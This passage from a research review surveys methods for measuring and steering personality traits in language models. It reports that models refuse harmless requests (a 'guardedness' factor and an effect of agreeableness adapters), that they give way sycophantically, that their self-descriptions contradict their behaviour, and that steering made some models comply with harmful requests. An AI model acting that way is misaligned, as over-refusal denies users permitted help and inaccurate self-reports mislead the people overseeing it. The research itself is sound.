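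Steering worked only in some settings. In one test, Llama had to pick the five statements that suited it best from five extraverted and five introverted ones. Adding the extraversion direction, calculated from activations averaged over the prompt, shifted its choices steadily from introverted to extraverted. Adding the directions of greatest variance had no systematic effect. Steering also had no effect when the prompt described an extraverted character, and its effect on open-ended answers was hard to see.

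The researchers suggest that Llama may follow an explicit description more closely than a change to its activations, and that a trait may occupy several directions. Another possible explanation is that they steered with the regression weights, which can point well away from the direction in which characters differ, as the earlier example shows. Steering with the difference between the average extraverted and the average introverted character would test this.

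### Scoring a trait by interpolation

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, propose a way to score traits from activations without asking the model to describe itself. The model answers questions under three kinds of prompt, which encourage the trait, discourage it or are neutral. A judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scores only the encouraged and discouraged answers, from 0 to 100. The neutral score depends on where the neutral activations lie between the other two averages:

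position = (neutral − discouraged) · (encouraged − discouraged) / |encouraged − discouraged|²

score = discouraged score + position × (encouraged score − discouraged score)

Suppose the judge gives the discouraged answers 10 on average and the encouraged ones 90. If the neutral activations project to a point 60 percent of the way along the line from discouraged to encouraged, the model's score is 10 + 0.6 × 80 = 58. Positions below 0 count as 0, and those above 1 count as 1.

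Ma and colleagues compared this with two inventories and with a judge's scores for ordinary open-ended answers, using ten variants of the questions for each method. The table shows some of the averages and standard deviations for Qwen 2.5-7B, all on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-item inventory | 47.5 ± 10.5 | 75.0 ± 5.9 | 45.0 ± 18.1 |
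| 120-item inventory | 66.7 ± 12.8 | 88.5 ± 4.2 | 38.5 ± 9.0 |
| Judged open-ended answers | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 93.3 ± 0.7 | 28.8 ± 2.9 |
| Interpolation | 42.9 ± 2.5 | 93.4 ± 0.7 | 36.5 ± 0.8 |

Interpolation was the most stable method for every trait and model tested. The fairest comparison is with the judged open-ended answers, since both methods used the same kind of questions. Interpolation's improvement over them is large for extraversion and negligible for agreeableness. Part of the improvement is probably because the judge scores only answers from the two extremes, where most should be clear cases, and never has to decide how extraverted an ambiguous answer is.

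A method can also be stable without being accurate, as it would be if it gave every model a score of 50. The four methods put Qwen's extraversion anywhere from 42.9 to 66.7, and the comparison doesn't show which is most accurate. Ma and colleagues claim only that their method varies less, and they acknowledge that the neutral activations may not lie near the line between the extremes. In that case, the projection discards most of what distinguishes the neutral activations.

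In both Qwen and Llama 3 8B, all four methods rank neuroticism lowest and extraversion second lowest. But most chat models show this socially desirable profile, so the agreement is weak evidence that the methods measure five separate traits. Three default models are also far too few for a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

Interpolation would be more useful for comparing characters. A researcher could replace the neutral prompt with "You are Tony Soprano" and calculate where the model's activations fall on each of the five lines. Repeating this for several hundred characters would produce trait scores that don't depend on any inventory, as the matrix requires.

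### Are trait vectors at right angles?

Separate scores for five traits are easiest to interpret if the trait vectors are at right angles. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that personality traits appear in a model's activations as "approximately orthogonal" directions. They used Chen and colleagues' contrastive method to extract ten vectors from Qwen 2.5-7B, one for each end of each Big Five trait, such as "outgoing" and "solitary" for extraversion.

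This method has no step that forces the vectors apart, so any orthogonality would be a finding. But several of the cosines between supposedly separate traits are large:

| Pair of vectors | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Calm and dependable | 0.751 |
| Outgoing and careless | 0.635 |
| Nervous and careless | 0.601 |
| Calm and careless | −0.714 |

A cosine of 0.751 means an angle of only 41 degrees. Some pairs may well be close to orthogonal, but the set as a whole is not. Feng and colleagues attribute these overlaps to associations in the training text, where calm people are often reliable too.

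Because the calm and dependable directions overlap, a character whose activation moves one unit along the calm direction, and changes in no other way, also rises by 0.751 in its projection onto the dependable direction. It will seem more dependable only because it is calmer. Solving for both amounts together correctly gives one unit of calm and none of dependability, but for this pair it also more than doubles the variance in the estimates caused by random noise in the activations. Researchers could instead make the vectors orthogonal by subtracting the overlap from one of them, but they would have to choose which one keeps its original direction.

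Feng and colleagues also tested whether the vectors have separate effects. They held the outgoing vector at a fixed strength and added varying amounts of the compassionate vector. A judge's scores for extraversion changed by at most 1.2 points out of 100, while its scores for agreeableness rose from about 85 to 98 at the best layer. This result is encouraging but covers only one pair of vectors. In another test, the nervous vector at strength 2 raised nervousness by 83.8 points and carelessness by 15.4. Overlapping vectors can therefore still control traits fairly selectively, even though their projections are hard to separate.

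PERSONA also includes a comparison with the BFI-44 that reverses the regression design, in which Feng and colleagues set the activations by steering and then measured the traits. They had GPT-4o rewrite the questionnaire's items as everyday scenarios and GPT-4.1-mini rate the steered model's answers. Three human experts rated 200 responses on the same scale, and their average ratings correlated at about 0.91 with GPT-4.1-mini's. For most vectors, steering strength correlated above 0.9 with the matching trait score. The dependable vector was an exception, probably because the model already scored close to the maximum.

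A high correlation here means that the trait score rises steadily as researchers increase the strength of one vector in one model. It doesn't show that projections onto that vector would rank a few hundred characters in the same order as their questionnaire scores. Steering leaves everything else about the starting point unchanged, whereas two equally outgoing characters can differ in hundreds of other ways that affect their projections.

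### An unpublished comparison with trained adapters

*Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), an unpublished draft dated 8 September, extends the comparison to a model's weights. It builds on *Persona Cartography* (2026), which trained adapters to strengthen or weaken Big Five traits. An adapter is a small trained change to a model's weights that can be added or removed. The draft describes 134 adapters for Qwen3.5-4B, one per trait adjective, including Goldberg's 100 markers. Factor analysis of the similarities between the weight changes gave five factors, whose congruence with the Big Five ranged from 0.41 to 0.68, well short of the usual threshold of 0.85. *Factor analysis of the adapter Gram* explains that the project extracted five factors to make the comparison, although parallel analysis suggested nine. When the researchers prompted the unmodified model with the same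 traits, the similarities between its activations correlated at 0.70 with those between the weight changes. Of the two questionnaires, the BFI-44 gave scores that mostly reflected a tendency to agree, and *Personality in weight space* reports that its agreeableness scores correlated at −0.15 with a judge's ratings of behaviour. TRAIT, a test with 1,600 scenario questions, distinguished high from low adapters on all five traits.

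When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in half of each trait's training examples as a control, the factors disappeared, so the structure depends on consistent training data. To test whether the weights add anything to those data, *The 100-trait sweep on Qwen2.5-3B* had earlier compared 100 adapters with embeddings of their training text, subtracting the rejected answers from the preferred ones. The average congruence with the Big Five was 0.750 for the weights and 0.731 for the text, and the text did better on two of the five traits. The adapters may therefore have reproduced a structure already in the answers, which another language model had written to illustrate English trait words. The draft reports no such comparison for the 134 newer adapters.

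## Building trait dimensions from model behaviour

Many habits people notice in chatbots have no obvious place in the Big Five. A chatbot may refuse a harmless request, add an unwanted disclaimer, or end every answer with an offer of more help. Researchers can follow the psychologists' procedure but start from a list of behaviours on which models seem to differ, rather than from human traits.

### 300 questions about chatbot habits

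Contreras drew the 12 topics for his questionnaire, including flattery, refusal, hedging and apology, from research on how post-training changes models. For each topic he wrote 20 statements, which a model rates from 1 to 5, and five scenarios, in which it picks one of four replies. About half the statements were reverse-keyed.

Nearly all models deny doing anything "unnecessarily", so Contreras instead worded one refusal item as declining requests that others might consider acceptable. The items also leave out words such as "always" and "never", which tend to get the same answer from every model.

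Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. Contreras ran a factor analysis of the 240 statements using the answers from the first 15 runs. He kept a statement only if it loaded at least 0.40 on one factor and less than 0.30 on the others, which left 100 statements on five factors.

| Factor | Statements | High end | Example of a statement | Answer that raises the score |
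|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | adapts to the user, engages | treats each exchange as a single question and answer | disagree |
| Deference | 26 | stays in scope, withholds judgment | suggests better approaches without being asked | disagree |
| Guardedness | 16 | refuses ambiguous requests | would rather refuse too much than too little | agree |
| Boldness | 10 | original, confident, opinionated | takes creative risks | agree |
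| Verbosity | 19 | adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | tends to end with a caveat | agree |

The other 15 runs, from the same 25 models, gave almost the same factors, with a Tucker congruence of at least 0.957 for each. In a harder test, Contreras repeated the analysis 17 times, leaving out a different developer's models each time. At least 90 of the 100 statements stayed on the same factor every time. However, the congruence for verbosity fell to 0.611 without OpenAI's four models, so that factor depends heavily on them.

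The five factors fit the data poorly in a confirmatory factor analysis. The usual measure, the comparative fit index, shows how much better the proposed factors fit than a model in which no two statements correlate. A perfect fit scores 1, and Contreras had decided in advance that anything above 0.90 would be adequate. The index was 0.53 when each statement could load on only one factor, and 0.65 when statements could load on several. It tends to fall as the number of statements per factor rises, and using only the four best statements for each factor raised it to 0.86. The five factors are a repeatable summary of these models' answers, but they leave many of the correlations between statements unexplained.

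### Traits or habits of answering?

Contreras started with a balanced set of statements, but the final scales aren't balanced. Disagreeing raises the score on all 55 statements for responsiveness and deference, while agreeing raises it on all 45 for guardedness, boldness and verbosity. A model that agreed with everything would score as guarded, bold, verbose, unresponsive and undeferential.

Some of the scoring makes little sense as a description of behaviour. To score high on responsiveness, a model should deny both that it treats instructions as a starting point and that it follows them exactly when it knows a better approach. To score high on boldness, it should agree both that it states things plainly without qualification and that it reminds users that individual situations differ.

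The statements about taking the initiative show the same problem. Contreras kept 12 of them. The four that describe a model volunteering things, such as help with related tasks, all loaded on the verbosity factor. The other eight, which describe a model that waits for the user, all loaded on the responsiveness factor. If initiative were one trait, agreement with the first group should go with disagreement with the second, and all 12 statements should load on the same factor. Instead, they load on two factors that correlate at only 0.16.

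Meyer and colleagues found the same pattern in human inventories, but their method of separating trait from bias needs items keyed in both directions, so it won't work on these scales as they stand. Contreras reports that the gaps between forward- and reverse-keyed items within a factor are small. But he seems to be using the keys he assigned when he wrote the items, which don't match the directions he used in his final scoring.

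A single tendency to agree can't explain all five factors, because it would produce only one. It would also make boldness and verbosity rise together, yet they correlate at −0.12. But models may have several narrower habits of answering, such as agreeing with anything that sounds restrained. Contreras has released his data, so another researcher could pair statements with opposite meanings and check how much of each factor remains.

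The same doubt affects his comparison with the Big Five. None of the 25 correlations between his factors and the BFI-44 traits was significant after correction for the number of tests, and Contreras concludes that the factors are distinct from the Big Five. The largest correlation, between boldness and extraversion, was 0.53. With only 25 models, the true value could plausibly be between 0.17 and 0.77, so the data can neither rule out nor establish a strong relationship. Contreras also scored extraversion from forward-keyed items alone, because the full scale was unreliable, so a tendency to agree would raise both scores and could inflate the correlation.

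Models also ranked differently when they chose between replies to a scenario than when they responded to statements about themselves. Contreras found an average correlation across models of −0.07 between statements and scenarios on the same topics. A model that described itself as brief was no more likely than others to choose the brief reply. The statements and the scenarios can't both be good measures of the same traits.

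### What 151 readers saw

Contreras then compared the models' self-descriptions with their behaviour. He wrote 20 ordinary requests, such as how many litter boxes two cats need, and collected five answers to each from every model. Three language models judged all 2,500 answers, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. For each factor, the people and the judges rated the same statement, such as that the AI held back from fully engaging with what the user asked.

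| Factor | Self-description and human ratings | Self-description and model judges | Human ratings and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judges rated the differences between models in broadly the same way, but the models' self-descriptions barely matched those ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, but people rated it far more guarded than average.

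Imprecise ratings make any correlation look weaker. A typical model's human score came from 37 ratings, and Contreras estimated the reliability of these scores by splitting each model's ratings at random and comparing the halves. Two measures with reliabilities r₁ and r₂ can correlate at no more than about √(r₁ × r₂). For verbosity the limit is √(0.99 × 0.31), or roughly 0.56, so the observed 0.40 is about 71 percent of that limit. For guardedness the limit is 0.78 and the observed correlation was negative, so noise in the ratings does little to explain the result.

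Verbosity is therefore the one partial success, though with only 25 models its confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Models' self-described verbosity had a correlation of only 0.12 with word count, but 0.35 with how often they offered further help, so it may have more to do with unrequested extras than with length.

The choice of requests may have hidden some agreement between self-descriptions and human ratings of guardedness, because even a cautious model has no reason to hold back on a request about litter boxes. On the four requests meant to test caution, including one for a thriller scene about getting a fake driving licence, the correlation between the two was 0.35. The confidence interval still included zero, and four requests are too few to show whether they agree.

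Contreras argues that human trait vocabulary can't explain the gap between self-description and behaviour, because his items don't use it. That seems right, but the gap could have other causes. If the scales mostly measure habits of answering, they were unlikely to predict behaviour. The raters also judged one sentence based on each factor's name, and some names fit their statements badly. For example, the deference sentence was about yielding to the user's judgment, but the deference scale includes a statement about matching the length of an answer to the question. A poor name is a less convincing explanation for guardedness, since its sentence matches many of its statements fairly well.

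The table also shows a risk of using language models as judges. On responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. A researcher with no human raters would have concluded that the scale worked. The difference between the two correlations is only just significant, and wouldn't be after correction for testing five factors. The judges' bias towards length is clearer, as their verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's.

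### Four factors in 2,500 conversations

*Persona Cartography* is mainly about training adapters for the Big Five, but it also searches for trait dimensions without starting from human traits. The researchers collected 2,500 conversations of 15 turns with one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In each conversation, a simulated user had one of 25 personality types and followed one of 100 scripts, so the model met many kinds of people and situations.

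At the end of each conversation, the researchers added a questionnaire of 72 items, each a choice between two options. They analysed the answers much as Contreras did, using factor analysis with an oblique rotation, and found four factors:

- tone
- initiative, which accounted for the most variance
- didacticism, or a tendency to lecture
- epistemic caution, or care about claiming to know things

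Cronbach's alpha ranged from 0.72 to 0.87. Contreras's values were higher, all at least 0.93, but response bias may have raised them because each of his scales is keyed in only one direction. A tendency to agree cannot affect a choice between two options, although a model may still favour whichever option comes first.

The model answered with the conversation still in its context, so it could base its answers on what it had just written, whereas the 25 models in Contreras's study had only a statement to rate. To check whether the factors depended on Llama's own view of the conversations, the researchers had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer the questionnaire about the same conversations. The factors partly replicated, as they did when other models held the conversations. An outside reader can therefore detect some of the structure, but nobody has compared these scores with human ratings.

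The researchers also trained two adapters for initiative, one to raise it and one to lower it. The first worked, but the second had a weaker effect and was less specific to initiative. Both also lowered epistemic caution, when adapters trained in opposite directions should have moved each of the other factors in opposite directions or not at all. Either the training procedure itself makes the model less cautious, or the relationship between initiative and caution is not linear.

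### Differences between models and differences between conversations

The two studies took their factors from different kinds of variation, although some of the factors' names sound related. Didacticism resembles verbosity, and one might expect a model that scores high on boldness to score low on epistemic caution.

| | Contreras | *Persona Cartography* |
|---|---|---|
| What the factors describe | Differences between 25 models | Differences between one model's conversations |
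| What comes before each question | Nothing | A 15-turn conversation |
| Format | 240 statements, rated from 1 to 5 | 72 choices between two options |
| Factors | Responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness, verbosity | Tone, initiative, didacticism, epistemic caution |
| Check on behaviour | Human ratings | Adapters for initiative |

Verbosity is meant to show which chatbot adds the most unwanted advice, while didacticism might show whether Llama lectures nervous users more than confident ones. Llama could be the least didactic model overall and still lecture one of these groups much more than the other.

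Contreras's data give little information about variation within a model. He calculated alpha separately for each model, treating its 30 runs as 30 respondents. Most of the values were close to zero or negative, as expected from repeated runs without assigned characters. The five factors are stable differences between models, and variation within a model was mostly noise.

A single experiment could examine both levels. Researchers would have 25 or more models hold the same few hundred conversations, with the same questions at the end of each. The score of model m in conversation c then splits into two parts:

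score = average of model m + (score − average of model m).

A factor analysis of the models' averages finds the dimensions on which models differ. A second analysis, of what remains after subtracting those averages, finds the dimensions on which conversations with the same model differ. Tucker congruence can then show whether the two sets of factors match. For initiative, the experiment might also show whether Contreras failed to find a single factor because models don't differ that way, or because his statements about volunteering prompted different answering habits from his statements about waiting.

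### Scoring the behaviour directly

Both questionnaires rely on models' answers to questions. Researchers can instead have someone score the models' behaviour, which is closer to how psychologists use ratings by acquaintances.

*Identifying Personality Factors in Large Language Models using a Psycho-Lexical Approach* follows the dictionary method most closely. The researchers held interview-like conversations with various language models, giving a sample of 400, and rated the models' behaviour on adjectives that people commonly use to describe personality. Factor analysis gave five factors: antagonism, spirit, conscientiousness, negative introversion and simple-mindedness. The researchers conclude that models and people have different traits.

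The names alone are weak evidence for that. Conscientiousness is one of the Big Five, antagonism is the usual name for the low end of agreeableness, and negative introversion is at least somewhat related to extraversion. Comparing the loadings with human loadings on the same adjectives would be a better test. The sample also combines different models, so a factor could come from differences between models, between interviews, or both.

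Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, studied whether strengthening one trait in a language model also changed others. They chose 24 traits from psychology and AI safety, including cooperation, spitefulness and power-seeking. They strengthened one trait at a time in three models, using instructions, examples in the prompt or further training, and had GPT-5.6-luna score the resulting answers on all 24. They had first removed test questions that also brought out other traits, which makes it less likely that two traits seemed related merely because their questions overlapped.

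A factor analysis gave three clusters of traits, which accounted for about half of the variance. These factors describe which behaviours change together when someone modifies a model, so they can help developers anticipate what else will change when they train for one trait.

Hunter and colleagues also tested how closely these connections follow human ones. They matched each trait to the nearest human one and had Claude Opus 5.5 estimate how strongly the human traits correlate. These estimates were somewhat informative about the side effects of fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.32. Results from fine-tuning other models were much more informative, with a correlation of 0.71. Some side effects were the opposite of what the human pattern would suggest. For example, models trained to be cooperative became less agreeable and more willing to help with harmful requests, though one would expect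 cooperation and agreeableness to rise together in people.

The modified models also changed in ways that didn't depend on the trait Hunter and colleagues were training. They call these changes drift. In Qwen3.5-9B, drift made the model more like its base model. Something similar might explain why both adapters for initiative lowered epistemic caution. Drift also complicates the factor analysis, because two traits that drift together will correlate across the modified models even if neither affects the other.

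### What nobody asks about

Dropping the human traits removes one set of assumptions, but someone still has to decide which behaviours to measure. *Persona Cartography* calls its method unsupervised, which is true of the factor analysis but not of the choice of the 72 questions, the simulated users and the scripts. If no question is about humour, the analysis can't find a humour factor, however much the model's jokes vary between conversations.

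The same tendency in a model can also look like the most important dimension or like noise, depending on how many questions cover it. Suppose that answers about caution correlate at 0.4 with each other and not at all with anything else. By the earlier formula, 20 questions about caution produce a component with an eigenvalue of 1 + 19 × 0.4 = 8.6. Five questions give 2.6, and two give 1.4. With 2,500 conversations and 72 questions, random answers alone would produce a largest eigenvalue of nearly 1.4.

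Contreras gave each of his 12 topics the same number of statements, which avoids the most obvious imbalance. But he chose the topics from behaviours researchers had already studied, mostly because they caused problems. A questionnaire with 20 statements about refusal and 20 about verbosity was likely to produce traits like guardedness or verbosity. The topics also overlap. Refusal, hedging and dwelling on worst cases all involve caution, so caution had more chances to appear than, say, curiosity.

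Factor analysis also misses anything that all the models do equally. If every chatbot flatters its users to the same degree, flattery won't appear as a factor, even though it may be the first thing a new user would notice. Human personality research has the same limitation, but it matters more with models because developers can copy each other's training methods and give a whole generation of chatbots the same fault.

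Psychologists reduced their own influence on which traits they measured by starting with the words in a dictionary, but no comparable list of words exists for chatbots. The nearest substitute might be the words users use when they complain about a model, praise it or explain why they switched to another. A researcher could collect several thousand of these descriptions, remove the ones about price and speed, and have people rate conversations on the rest. Users notice only some of what a model does, but they would mention behaviours that researchers hadn't thought to include.

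## Testing whether a dimension predicts and controls behaviour

A trait score is of little use unless it relates to what a model does outside the test. Researchers need to check whether the score predicts this behaviour, whether changing the model along that dimension changes the behaviour, and whether the model's other traits remain unchanged.

A dimension can pass one of these tests and fail the others. If a chatbot's longer answers usually contain more caveats, length predicts caution, but asking for longer answers may only produce padding. An adapter might make a model anxious on demand, but if the model's ordinary conversations never differ in anxiety, an anxiety score can't predict anything about them. Steering a model towards warmth could make it warmer but also make it agree with false claims.

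### Do self-reports predict choices?

In Contreras's study, models' self-descriptions correlated with human ratings at only 0.09 on average. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a more specific questionnaire would do better. Even in people, broad traits predict single choices weakly, with correlations rarely above 0.20. Questionnaires based on the theory of planned behaviour, from social psychology, cover one particular action: what the person thinks of it, whether they feel pressure from others, how much control they have, and whether they intend to do it. Instead of rating how cautious they are, as on a Big Five questionnaire, respondents might say whether they intend to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game. In people, the theory's predictions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

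Eleven chat models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, did four tasks:

- In a card game, the model decided how many cards to turn over, knowing that some carried penalties.
- It answered a moral dilemma, read a conflicting opinion and answered again. The share of changed answers measured sycophancy, or giving way to other people's views.
- It answered factual questions and rated its confidence twice.
- It took a text version of the Implicit Association Test, which looks for stereotyped pairings of words.

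Each model did these without an assigned character, under 27 settings that combined three temperatures, three random seeds and three wordings of the system prompt. The planned-behaviour questionnaire had two versions per task, each about a different policy, such as relying on one's own judgment or deferring when uncertain. The table shows how strongly the answers correlated with behaviour within each model, averaged over models.

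| Task | Questionnaire and task in the same conversation | In separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in factual answers | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The Big Five did much worse. Even in the same conversation, the best trait for each of the first three tasks reached only 0.06 to 0.07, and every confidence interval included zero.

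### Why the same conversation inflates agreement

A model that has just endorsed relying on its own judgment still has the questionnaire in its context when it faces the dilemma, and that text can work like an instruction. After the questionnaire about independent judgment, models almost never changed their answers. Without it in context, several of the same models changed at least three quarters of their answers. Their self-reports were fairly stable between the two arrangements, with a correlation of 0.59, but their behaviour was not (−0.02).

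Someone auditing a chatbot in a single conversation could therefore conclude that it resists pressure even though it usually gives in. To avoid this, Kocielnik and colleagues recommend separate conversations, since users don't normally begin a conversation with a questionnaire about independence.

The correlation for confidence mostly remained after the separation, but much of it came from three models. Claude 4.5 Haiku, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.3 70B had correlations between 0.86 and 0.97, while seven of the other eight had correlations of 0.15 or below.

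### How fair was the comparison with the Big Five?

Kocielnik and colleagues argue that noisy measurement can't explain the poor results for the Big Five, because the scales' average alphas were 0.79 to 0.86, about the same as in people. But those alphas come from runs in which the models played 30 assigned characters. The correlations of 0.06 to 0.07 come from the runs without characters, where the alphas were 0.24 to 0.72. The 0.24 was for extraversion, which wasn't used in any of the correlations, and the other four traits had alphas of at least 0.61.

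Noise of that size would reduce a true correlation of 0.20 to about 0.20 × √0.61 = 0.16. The confidence interval for neuroticism in the card game ran from −0.10 to 0.15, and an equally wide interval around 0.07 would reach 0.19. The results therefore don't rule out that the Big Five predict models' choices about as weakly as they predict people's. The traits also had little room to vary, since the runs differed only in temperature, seed and the wording of the system prompt.

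The scoring favoured the planned-behaviour questionnaire. Its behaviour score measures how well the model's choices fit the policy in the question, and each correlation pools both policies. Suppose a model rates independent judgment 5 and deference 1 in all 27 runs, and always acts on its own judgment. Its behaviour scores 1 for the first policy and 0 for the second, so the correlation is 1 even though nothing varies between runs. This shows that the model rates the policy it follows more highly, but it is only two distinct data points, not 54. The Big Five give one score per run, so they can't benefit in this way.

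Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge the asymmetry and defend it because specificity is the advantage they wanted to test. They also ran a stricter analysis that correlated the difference between a model's answers about the two policies with the difference in its behaviour. The correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.46 for the card game but fell from 0.47 to −0.02 for sycophancy.

Pooling may also explain the odd result for implicit bias. Kocielnik and colleagues interpret it as models giving more stereotyped answers when they report a stronger intention to be unbiased, as sometimes happens in people who try to suppress a bias. But the models' word pairings hardly changed between conversations. If a model always endorses being unbiased and always gives stereotyped answers, the pooled correlation is strongly negative even though no run is more biased than another.

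The Big Five did somewhat better at comparing models. Models with higher average neuroticism turned over fewer cards, as one would expect from people. However, this comparison included only 11 models and was one of eight that paired a trait with a task. In another, openness was strongly related to implicit bias, but in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

Assigning characters to the models didn't restore the lost correlations. In separate conversations, it made the models' descriptions of themselves more stable in three quarters of the combinations of model and task. But the correlation for sycophancy reached only 0.09, and for confidence it fell from 0.53 to 0.38. A company could therefore give its chatbot a persona that describes itself quite differently but makes much the same choices. This is some evidence against the view that traits belong to the characters a model plays, though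 nobody had picked these characters for how they would behave in a card game or a quiz.

### Ten adapters for the Big Five

Control needs a different kind of experiment, in which researchers change the trait and watch what happens. *Persona Cartography* reports the largest one for the Big Five, with ten adapters, one to raise and one to lower each trait. The full set of tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a smaller set used five Qwen and Gemma models. Training an adapter took four steps:

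1. The researchers wrote a short description of the desired character, for example that it is high in extraversion, is not low in it, and doesn't vary on the other four traits.
2. Another language model, the teacher, wrote a preferred and a rejected answer to each of many questions.
3. Training adjusted the adapter to make the preferred answers more likely than the rejected ones.
4. Further training used text in which the model reflected on its own character or talked to itself.

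In earlier attempts, the model being trained wrote the rejected answers. Having the teacher write both the preferred and rejected answers worked better, presumably because they then differed mainly in the trait.

Scaling an adapter means multiplying all of its weight changes, ΔW, by the same number, and combining two adapters means adding both sets of changes to the original weights, W:

W′ = W + s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂

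If an adapter raises a particular weight by 0.02, scaling the adapter by 2 raises the weight by 0.04, and scaling it by −1 lowers the weight by 0.02. A researcher can therefore strengthen, weaken or reverse a trait without new training.

All ten adapters moved their own trait more than any other, both in a judge's ratings of the model's writing and in its answers to multiple-choice questions. In all six models, the target trait changed fairly steadily with the scale. The other traits also moved to some extent. Combining an adapter for low conscientiousness with one for high extraversion put each of those two traits about where its own adapter had put it, but the effects on the other three were harder to predict. Larger changes also damaged the model. With five adapters active in Llama, accuracy on general-knowledge questions became much more likely to fall once the scales added up to more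 than about 2.

The adapters also affected behaviour that matters for safety. Gemma-3-27B tends to become frustrated, even desperate, when users keep asking it to solve an impossible puzzle. Over eight turns, lowering neuroticism reduced its frustration and raising neuroticism increased it. Reversing the high-neuroticism adapter reduced frustration about as well as applying the low-neuroticism one, which is good evidence that the two changes are roughly opposite.

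Lowering agreeableness made Llama comply more with harmful requests. The description of agreeableness included both compliance and concern for others, and the concern for others seems to have mattered more. Raising agreeableness made Llama harder to trick into harmful answers but also made it refuse more harmless requests. Adding high conscientiousness kept most of this resistance with few extra refusals.

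Some of these changes had little to do with the target trait. A control adapter, trained in the same way but with a description that told the model not to vary on any of the five traits, still changed Gemma's frustration. It also changed how often Llama apologised when a user wrongly accused it of a mistake, by almost as much as the adapter for high agreeableness did.

The fair comparison is therefore with the control adapter, not the unmodified model. If the unmodified model apologised 40 percent of the time, the control 60 percent and the agreeable version 65 percent, only 5 points of the 25-point increase would be specific to agreeableness. The control is an imperfect baseline, because telling a model not to vary on five traits may itself push it towards a bland, compliant character.

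### Traits and performance on tests

Psychologists have found that personality is related to how well people do on mental tasks. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, looked for similar relationships in eight open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each trait, they identified neurons (individual numbers that a layer computes before adding its result to the residual stream) that were active more often in text high in the trait, and others that were active more often in text low in it. To raise the trait, they boosted the first group and suppressed the second. They then gave each model six standard tests under ten conditions, with a high and a low setting for each of the Big Five.

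Of 19 comparisons between the high and low settings, 14 went in the direction that human research predicts. High openness generally beat low openness, for example, and low neuroticism had a slight advantage over high neuroticism.

The study gives no chance baseline for this result. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, 14 or more of the 19 would match the human findings about 3 percent of the time. But the comparisons aren't independent, because the same models took the same tests under every condition. A single difference between desirable and undesirable settings would also produce most of the matches. In human research, high openness, conscientiousness and extraversion and low neuroticism mostly predict better performance, so if steering a model towards an undesirable character simply makes it less careful, all four traits will seem to match. The reported rates for individual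 traits also imply more than 19 comparisons, so the count is uncertain.

The method had large effects that were unrelated to any particular trait. Across the four models of similar size, all ten conditions (high and low for each trait) raised the average score on following instructions, by 11 to 15 points, and lowered the average on a test of multi-step reasoning, in one case by almost 40 points. Since both settings of every trait damaged reasoning, the damage probably comes from interfering with the neurons. Comparing high with low removes the damage the two settings share, but not the extra damage if one setting does more, and low extraversion caused the largest loss in reasoning. Boosting and suppressing equally large groups of randomly chosen neurons would show how much of the effect has to do with personality.

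### Which traits can steering change?

Most steering studies cover only a few traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested 53 in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The traits included the Big Five, general styles such as sarcasm, and traits relevant to therapists, primary school teachers and AI agents. The researchers extracted a direction for each trait by the contrastive method and added it to the activations at increasing strengths. gpt-oss-20b scored how strongly the answers showed the trait on a scale from 0 to 100.

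The traits fall into three groups, based on their score without steering and their average gain at full steering strength. A trait is a default if it scores at least 70 without steering and gains no more than 10 points. It is steerable if it starts below 70 and gains at least 10. It is resistant if it starts below 70 and its score barely changes, or if the method yields no usable examples, as when gpt-oss-20b refused to write answers for "evil".

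| Kind of trait | Number | Qwen3-8B: default, steerable, resistant | gpt-oss-20b: default, steerable, resistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist | 17 | 6, 10, 1 | 6, 10, 1 |
| General | 19 | 3, 16, 0 | 7, 7, 5 |
| Teacher | 8 | 6, 2, 0 | 7, 1, 0 |
| AI agent | 9 | 9, 0, 0 | 9, 0, 0 |

The defaults are mostly traits developers would want. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results judged seven of the therapist traits desirable and ten undesirable. Six of the desirable traits were defaults in both models, and none of the undesirable ones were. The largest gains came from exaggerated or unwelcome styles, including hyperbole in both models, impoliteness in Qwen and sycophancy in gpt-oss-20b.

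Part of this pattern follows from the scoring, because a trait that already scores 95 can't gain more than 5 points, however strongly its direction affects the model. Zeng and colleagues didn't systematically subtract the directions, so the audit can't show whether someone could make these models less ethical or less patient. They also didn't use random directions for comparison, and gpt-oss-20b judged both its own answers and Qwen's.

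Zeng and colleagues then steered Qwen along two directions at once, for all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, one dominated in 67, and both weakened in 40. In all 40, both traits were steerable rather than defaults. One of these pairs was angry and evil, though the two traits seem compatible. Pairs with more similar directions were, if anything, slightly more likely to fail.

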